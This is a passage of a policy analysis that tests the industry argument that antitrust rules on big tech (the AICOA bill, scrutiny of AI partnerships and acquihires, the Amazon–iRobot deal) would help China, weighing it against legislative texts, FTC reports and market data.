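Tax data support Fang's claim about the payments. Siviq's *American Global Strategies LLC*, compiled from non-profit tax returns, lists $2,812,500 from CCIA for policy consulting across three returns, the latest for 2024. The data don't show that CCIA paid for the letter, or that any of the money went to Ratcliffe. "Secretly" is fair if it means Congress did not learn of the payments from the letter, but CCIA reported them to the tax authorities.

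The officials' financial ties are a reason to check their claims, but don't make the claims false. Most of the claims are about what the bill says, so anyone can check them by reading it.

### Would the bill spare Chinese companies?

No version of AICOA limits its rules to American companies, and the 2022 versions probably covered TikTok, the most important Chinese-owned platform in the United States. Jay Sykes, in *The American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (2022), written for the Congressional Research Service, listed TikTok among the platforms that the May draft might cover, depending on how courts read the "critical trading partner" test. TikTok could meet the size threshold by having one billion users worldwide, so ByteDance would not need $550 billion in market value or American sales. NetChoice, which then had TikTok as a member, warned of ceding ground to foreign competitors,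 but the Senate's bill may well have applied to one of those competitors.

The claim is stronger against the 2026 bill, which drops the worldwide-user test. Reason's *A New Bipartisan Bill Promises Innovation and Choice. It Will Deliver Neither* (2026) lists the companies the bill would restrict as Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, all American. The bill would cover TikTok only if a company with average revenue of $175 billion over two years controlled it. The bill defines control as a stake of 25% or more, or some other form of substantial control. Whether it covers TikTok therefore depends on ByteDance's revenue and the ownership of TikTok's American business.

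Even if the bill spared every Chinese company, those companies would not necessarily gain. A smaller Chinese-owned shopping app could put its own goods first when Amazon could not, but so could a smaller American one. The businesses most likely to benefit from neutral rankings are those that already depend on the big platforms. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Klobuchar Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Lower Prices, Expand Consumer Choice* lists the American companies Yelp, DuckDuckGo and Mozilla among the bill's endorsers. Chinese rivals would gain much from the law only if it made Amazon or Google noticeably worse for users.

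The European Union's Digital Markets Act imposes similar rules, so the industry's claim can be tested there. The claim would have support if Chinese-owned apps had gained more users in the EU since the rules took effect than in comparable countries outside it. None of the letters or statements includes this comparison.

### Would it expose software and data?

CCIA's warning about state-owned enterprises may have been a fair criticism of the House bills in September 2021, but the Senate text had addressed it by March 2022. The Senate bill gave no rights to any business that was "a clear national security risk" or controlled by the Chinese government. Platforms did not have to connect or share data with anyone on an American sanctions or export-control list. Another clause barred any interpretation of the bill that would probably result in data going to the Chinese government. A platform could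 also defend a refusal by showing that it was narrowly tailored and reasonably necessary to protect privacy, safety or security.

The April 2022 letter mentioned none of this. It said that the House and Senate bills defined business users broadly enough to include foreign rivals, and warned of "unfettered access". The definitions did include foreign rivals, but the Senate bill did not give them unfettered access.

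The text still left a gap, because it excluded businesses that the Chinese government controlled, and a private Chinese company might not meet that description even if officials in Beijing could pressure it. To keep such a company out, an American platform would have had to argue that it was a security risk, a term the bill left undefined, or prove its defence in court and risk a penalty of up to 15% of its American revenue. Some platforms might have let in a developer they had doubts about to avoid a lawsuit. Klobuchar's May draft reduced that risk by exempting access that would create a "significant cybersecurity risk" and by requiring only that a platform's response be "reasonably tailored".

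The 2026 bill excludes businesses organised under Chinese law but makes the security defence harder to use. A company run from China but incorporated in Singapore might still qualify. A platform that defends its conduct on security grounds now needs clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard than before. It must also show that it applied its policy consistently and had no less anticompetitive option, and produce records of its reasons from the time. The drafters presumably want to stop companies from inventing a security reason after someone sues, but an engineer who has to block a suspicious app quickly may not record the reasons first. In a dispute over access, the platform can instead show, under the ordinary standard of proof, that its conduct did no material harm to competition.

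On this point, the industry has a better case against the current bill than it had against the 2022 drafts. The security review that the former officials requested would be a sensible way to test that case, particularly if it covered how many access requests under the European law come from Chinese companies and whether any have led to a breach.

### Does research depend on size?

David Cicilline, the Rhode Island Democrat who then chaired the House antitrust subcommittee, told Axios that the evidence was "just the opposite" of what the officials claimed. He argued that competition drives innovation and that the lack of it online had caused a decline that was itself a security threat. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that a monopolist has no reason to innovate because it has already captured its market. The American Economic Liberties Project (2021), which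 campaigns against monopoly, told House leaders that protecting dominant companies to compete with China would turn them into "state-supported national champions".

EFF overstates its case. Google and Meta spend heavily on AI research, partly because they fear that someone else's AI will replace their products. But this fear of competition supports EFF's broader point. Economists have disagreed for decades about whether large firms or competitive markets produce more innovation, and the answer seems to vary by industry.

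Laskai and Foster (2024) accept that the large technology companies bring security advantages, but argue that concentration can, over time, weaken a country's means of pursuing its interests. They add that worries about security and competitiveness have long hampered attempts to break up big American companies. EFF gives the example of AT&T, which made a similar argument in 1981, shortly before it agreed to a break-up. The American telecommunications industry survived, but AT&T is an imperfect precedent because AICOA would not break up the platforms.

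Complying with AICOA would cost too little to damage research much. The coalition letter cites an industry estimate, from CCIA's research arm and a consultancy, that the Digital Markets Act costs each large American platform about $200 million a year. That is about 0.1% of revenue for the smallest company the 2026 bill would cover, which would have revenue of $175 billion. Any serious cut in research would have to come from lost profits, penalties or delayed products.

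As evidence of delays, the letter cites a survey by ACT, a trade group that also signed the letter. Nearly 60% of developers in the EU and the UK reported that regulation had delayed launches, and small technology firms there lost an estimated $109,000 to $375,000 a year each from late access to AI models and late launches. But the survey covered AI regulation in general and included the UK, where the EU's Digital Markets Act doesn't apply, so the figures don't isolate the effect of that law. They also measure losses to small firms in Europe, while the China argument depends on whether large American platforms' research spending fell in the product lines covered by the European rules, compared with their other lines.

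### China's own crackdown

When the twelve officials wrote in September 2021, Beijing was in the middle of a campaign against its own technology companies. Xi Jinping had stopped the record stock market listing of Ant Group, Jack Ma's financial company, and in the week of the letter the Financial Times reported that regulators wanted to break up its payment app, Alipay. Axios observed that the letter ignored this campaign. Tom Wheeler of Brookings made the same objection, according to the News Media Alliance's *Intelligence Officials Express Concern Over Big Tech Breakup*.

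The crackdown suggests that the officials' account of China is incomplete. The Chinese government was supposedly building up its champions, but it was also willing to weaken one of them, so it evidently did not believe its ambitions required leaving large platforms alone.

China's crackdown on its own technology companies is weak evidence that regulation is harmless. Beijing may have wanted political control more than competition, and it may have made a mistake. AICOA would also work through American courts, with defences and appeals that Jack Ma did not have. The crackdown's effects are more useful evidence. If the Chinese companies under most pressure cut research and lost ground abroad, that would support the American industry's argument. If Chinese technology advanced anyway, national strength probably depends less on the size of consumer platforms than the letter assumed.

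### S. 4746 and the June 2026 letter

The sponsors of the new bill tried to reassure people worried about AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee's fact sheet, *The American Innovation and Choice Online Act (AICOA)*, says the bill does not authorise enforcers "to dictate AI development, product design, ranking policy or content outcomes". That sentence is not in the bill, which never mentions AI. But the bill's definition of an online platform includes a "digital assistant", so a big company's AI assistant could be covered if it had enough users. The assurance about ranking also goes too far, since the bill requires neutral ranking standards and lets courts order a company to change its conduct.

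The coalition letter of 11 June never names China. Apart from one reference to state-backed rivals, its foreign policy argument concerns Europe. It says that AICOA copies the Digital Markets Act, which American governments of both parties have opposed as unfair to American companies, and that passing it would let other countries defend similar laws. That is a plausible point about trade negotiations, but it doesn't show that China would gain. The letter also argues that existing law is working, and cites the government's two court victories over Google.

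CCIA, NetChoice, Chamber of Progress, TechNet and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce all signed. American Edge did not, but three recipients of its grants did: the Lexington Institute, the Small Business & Entrepreneurship Council and the Competitive Enterprise Institute. Not all of the opposition comes from groups with industry money. Herbert Hovenkamp, a leading antitrust scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, signed in a personal capacity.

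George Slover (2026), of the Center for Democracy & Technology, welcomed the bill in a 23 June letter to Grassley and Klobuchar but said the revisions were significant enough to need "a fresh review". The U.S. Senate's *American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (2026) record shows that the bill was referred to Grassley's committee, and there is no sign of a hearing or vote since. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

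## The China argument against scrutiny of AI mergers

AICOA would regulate how the largest platforms behave, not which companies they buy. In AI, acquisitions may matter more, because new AI companies need enormous amounts of money and computing power, and the firms with the most of both are often their competitors.

A large firm can buy an AI start-up outright, invest in it and supply it with computing power without buying it, or license its technology and hire its leaders. The last arrangement is increasingly common and, as Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026) explains, often avoids a formal merger review. The table gives examples of each. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), and those for Inflection and Scale AI come from LexisNexis. The Nvidia figures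 come from Kitson's *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation* (2026) and Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026).

| Deal | Form | Reported value |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Investment and computing power | $13.75bn |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Investment and computing power | $8bn |
| Google and Anthropic | Investment and computing power | $2.55bn |
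| Microsoft and Inflection | Licence and hiring | $650m |
| Meta and Scale AI | Hiring of the chief executive, without a takeover | $15bn |
| Nvidia and Groq | Licence and hiring | $17bn (some reports give $20bn) |
| Nvidia and Hugging Face | Takeover | $12.9bn |

### The FTC staff report on partnerships

The FTC's staff studied the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships using the companies' internal documents. The investors received equity and a share of revenue, and some also received exclusive rights or a right to be consulted. The AI developers also agreed to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services, which the staff called "circular spending". Anthropic reportedly committed in 2023 to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years. At least one developer could not release a new model on its own service before offering it through its partner's.

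The staff worried that a cloud company with a stake in one AI developer might keep scarce chips from the others. One of the companies wrote in 2023 that it could not serve "a growing number of startups" that needed short bursts of computing power. But chips were scarce everywhere that year, and the document doesn't show that a partnership caused the shortage. The staff also noted that switching providers is slow, as OpenAI still appeared to be moving to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after agreeing to use it. They added that the investors see sensitive information about developers whose products compete with their own.

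The partnerships also had clear benefits for the developers, including access to the investors' business customers and discounts on computing that were sometimes much larger than those advertised. The staff did not try to weigh the benefits against the risks, and wrote that the report was not a formal legal or economic analysis. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, was less cautious in the agency's press release, saying the report showed how such partnerships "can create lock-in" and "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs".

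Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner who became chairman days later, voted to publish the report but objected to its section on possible harms. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, told readers to skip that section or read it "with tremendous skepticism", because a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions. His objection is fair, but it applies equally to citing the report as evidence that the partnerships are harmless.

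### Merger review in 2026

Companies must notify the FTC and the Justice Department before completing a merger worth more than $133.9 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). The agencies can also investigate deals that were not reported or have already closed. But as HSF Kramer (2026) points out, advance review is meant to avoid having to "unscramble the eggs" by undoing a completed merger.

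Ferguson said in January 2026 that the FTC was starting to examine whether companies were using licence-and-hire deals to avoid merger review. No regulator had unwound such a deal at that point, according to LexisNexis. The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its agreement with Groq, an AI chip designer, to avoid a review (Stanciuc, *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, September 2026). *规避反垄断审查？* (许), a Chinese account of The New York Times' reporting, adds that Nvidia could be fined, but that the department was not expected to undo the deal and might find no wrongdoing. In October the department was also examining whether buying Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI.

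In other ways merger review has become easier for companies. A federal court in Texas struck down a much longer notification form that the FTC introduced in February 2025, and the old form returned on 19 March 2026 while the FTC appeals, according to Squire Patton Boggs. Koenig (2026), in *After Overhaul Nixed, FTC, DOJ Mull New Merger Rulemaking*, reported that the FTC and Justice Department were asking for public comment on another attempt to replace the old form. The Justice Department has also announced a faster review option, which lawyers quoted in Law360's *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option* consider friendly to business.

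### The trade groups' arguments

NetChoice set out its position in October 2025, when the White House asked which federal rules were holding back AI. In the group's submission, *Comment for the Record*, policy director Hedger (2025) asked the government to settle the antitrust cases it had inherited against large technology companies. Hedger called the cases "enormous restraints" on the companies' ability to keep the United States ahead in the AI race. The passage on the cases doesn't name China, but Hedger warned elsewhere in the submission that China was rapidly closing a small gap, which makes this the China argument.

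Hedger's main example was the government's search monopoly case against Google. In November 2024 the Justice Department proposed barring Google from owning any stake in a rival AI search product, which according to Hedger would have forced Google to pull its funding from Anthropic. The Trump administration dropped that request, and the judge later rejected the government's toughest remaining proposals. The example shows that an antitrust case can affect an AI partnership, but it is weaker evidence of damage, since Google could presumably have sold its shares to another investor without taking money out of Anthropic. The bigger loss would have been any future investment by Google.

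On merger review itself, Hedger drew a comparison with Europe rather than China. Hedger wanted the agencies to scrap the Biden administration's 2023 merger guidelines and the longer form, which NetChoice said had more than quadrupled the paperwork and added $350 million in costs. Hedger argued that because fewer young companies now reach the stock market, investors will fund AI start-ups only if a larger company might buy them later. This argument for easing merger review would apply even if China had no AI industry.

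Hedger cited Android, YouTube and Instagram as successful acquisitions. Instagram is a contested example. The FTC sued Meta, alleging that it bought Instagram to remove a rival, but a judge ruled for Meta in November 2025. All three products did well under their new owners, but that can't show how they would have done alone.

Hedger also argued that AI markets are already competitive, quoting the view of the judge in the Google case that chatbots are a "nascent competitive threat" to Google. That view supports lighter remedies against Google, but it is also a reason to scrutinize any deal that gives Google influence over one of those chatbots.

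CCIA and Chamber of Progress both signed the June 2026 letter against AICOA, but that letter was about conduct rules. Its signatories defended existing antitrust law, whereas NetChoice, in its 2025 submission, asked the government to loosen the merger rules then in force.

### Amazon and iRobot

In a November 2025 social media post about iRobot, the American maker of the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, NetChoice (2025) said that "misguided EU antitrust efforts" had cost hundreds of American jobs and "handed the robotics market over to China". ITIF (2025) similarly warned American regulators that hostility to large technology companies would weaken the United States against China.

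Amazon agreed to buy iRobot in August 2022 for about $1.7 billion. British regulators cleared the purchase in June 2023, but the European Commission opened an in-depth investigation on 6 July. Campaign groups including SOMO and the Open Markets Institute had objected to the deal. Writing for SOMO, Silva argued in *European Commission will investigate in-depth Amazon’s takeover of iRobot* that the deal would entrench Amazon's dominance at the expense of people's privacy and livelihoods.

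The Commission sent Amazon its formal objections that November. It thought Amazon might remove competing vacuum cleaners from its marketplace, make them less visible or raise their makers' costs (Radic and Pekarovic, 2024, *Whose Failure Is the Failed Amazon/iRobot Merger?*). Margrethe Vestager, the EU's competition chief, said such tactics would have been profitable for Amazon and could have meant higher prices and less innovation. CCIA's European arm called the push to block the deal "political" (Brussels Signal, 2024).

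Evans (2024) questions whether the Commission had a credible case, because the Digital Markets Act already prohibited much of the conduct the Commission feared. If that is right, conduct rules can make takeovers safer to allow, so trade associations that oppose the rules weaken their own case against blocking takeovers.

Amazon and iRobot abandoned the deal on 29 January 2024, saying they saw no path to approval in the EU. The FTC was still examining the deal and had not sued. iRobot announced about 350 job cuts the same day, and its chief executive, Colin Angle, stepped down. Reason (2025) reports that the company lost more than half its workforce between late 2023 and March 2025. iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, as *Blocked, Bankrupt, and Bought Abroad* recounts, and agreed on a restructuring with Shenzhen Picea Robotics, its main contract manufacturer. Picea was to take over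 the company in exchange for cancelling more than $260 million of debt.

A Chinese company did end up with the Roomba business, and the failed takeover probably contributed. Amazon could have absorbed iRobot's losses for years, and iRobot had spent almost 18 months waiting for a sale that never happened. But iRobot was in trouble before the deal collapsed. Truth on the Market's *A European Commission Challenge to iRobot’s Acquisition Is Unjustified* (2024), written to defend the takeover a week before it failed, says iRobot had lagged behind its competitors for two years. It also cites a November 2023 report that Chinese brands had nearly half of the robot vacuum market, and 55% in Europe. It attributes iRobot's weakness partly to the uncertainty of the review, but Chinese brands had built that position before the deal failed, so the failure could not have caused it.

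By early 2025, according to Reason, iRobot had less than 10% of the world market, while four Chinese companies, Roborock, Ecovacs, Dreame and Xiaomi, had more than half. Picea's takeover would raise the total Chinese share to about 63%. The two sets of figures may measure the market slightly differently, but they suggest that Chinese companies were already winning before the deal failed and kept winning afterwards. The United States may well have lost ownership of one brand because the deal failed, but a Chinese company was already making that brand's robots.

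iRobot's fate is also only loosely relevant to AI. Reason, which blames antitrust officials for the outcome, nevertheless says that buying vacuum cleaners from China is no threat to national security. The case has more bearing on robotics. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a congressional committee that China had made robots a priority and that American robotics firms might struggle to match its manufacturing. The failure may also have put off investors. Helen Greiner, a co-founder of iRobot, wrote when the deal collapsed that "robot investors need to make money to keep investing", and that China or other Asian countries would design and make the next generation of home robots. Fortune (2024) quoted the post. This combines the argument that start-ups need buyers with the China argument, and it is a better case than NetChoice's, because it doesn't depend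 on iRobot having been about to recover.

### Rivalry or scale

The case for scrutiny starts from the possibility that AI start-ups will displace today's giants. Ferguson wrote that AI may be the biggest challenge to the large technology companies since they became dominant, and that the FTC must stop them from controlling AI innovators "in order to blunt any potential competitive threats". In the same statement, he warned that rushing to regulate AI could push its development to "foreign states hostile to our national interests". He therefore accepted a version of the China argument against AI regulation but still wanted strong antitrust enforcement. In February 2026, Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal told the agencies that licence-and-hire deals consolidate the industry and could "stifle innovation".

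A natural extension of the argument made by Ferguson and the senators is that rivalry between AI laboratories keeps the United States ahead of China, though none of them made that claim. If a large firm buys a challenger and shelves its best idea, the country loses that idea too.

China's AI industry offers some support for this view. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that China's best models were several months or more behind America's, though Chinese developers had far less computing power, and described progress at DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Z.ai, for example, adopted a more efficient method of processing text that DeepSeek had developed. But Chan attributes China's progress to efficient engineering, smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad and training on the outputs of American models, among other things, and doesn't single out competition between laboratories. Progress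 at several firms is consistent with the rivalry argument but doesn't prove it.

The industry can answer with Chan's spending figures. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion over three years. Chan considers computing power a decisive American advantage if the race is simply to build the most capable AI, and Hedger argues that only the major technology companies could supply the resources early AI development needed. The FTC's staff report also contains better examples for the industry than iRobot. The team at DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, now builds Google's Gemini models, and Annapurna Labs, which Amazon bought in 2015, now designs Amazon's AI chips.

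Neither account fully fits OpenAI and Anthropic. They needed billions of dollars from large technology companies, as the industry would expect, but they raised it without being acquired. Their success is a good argument against banning such partnerships, but it gives regulators little reason to stop reviewing acquisitions.

Better evidence could help settle the dispute. The longer merger form was in force for 13 months, until March 2026. If it deterred investors, funding for the start-ups most likely to be sold should have fallen during that period, compared with funding for those heading for a stock market listing, and then recovered. Researchers could also track the technology and staff of Inflection, Adept and Character.AI, which made licence-and-hire deals with Microsoft, Amazon and Google in 2024, and compare their later work with that of similar start-ups that stayed independent. The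 FTC could use its powers to find out whether cloud companies gave other AI developers fewer chips or worse prices after investing in a partner. In China, researchers could compare independent laboratories with those inside large platforms such as Alibaba, after adjusting for the computing power each had.
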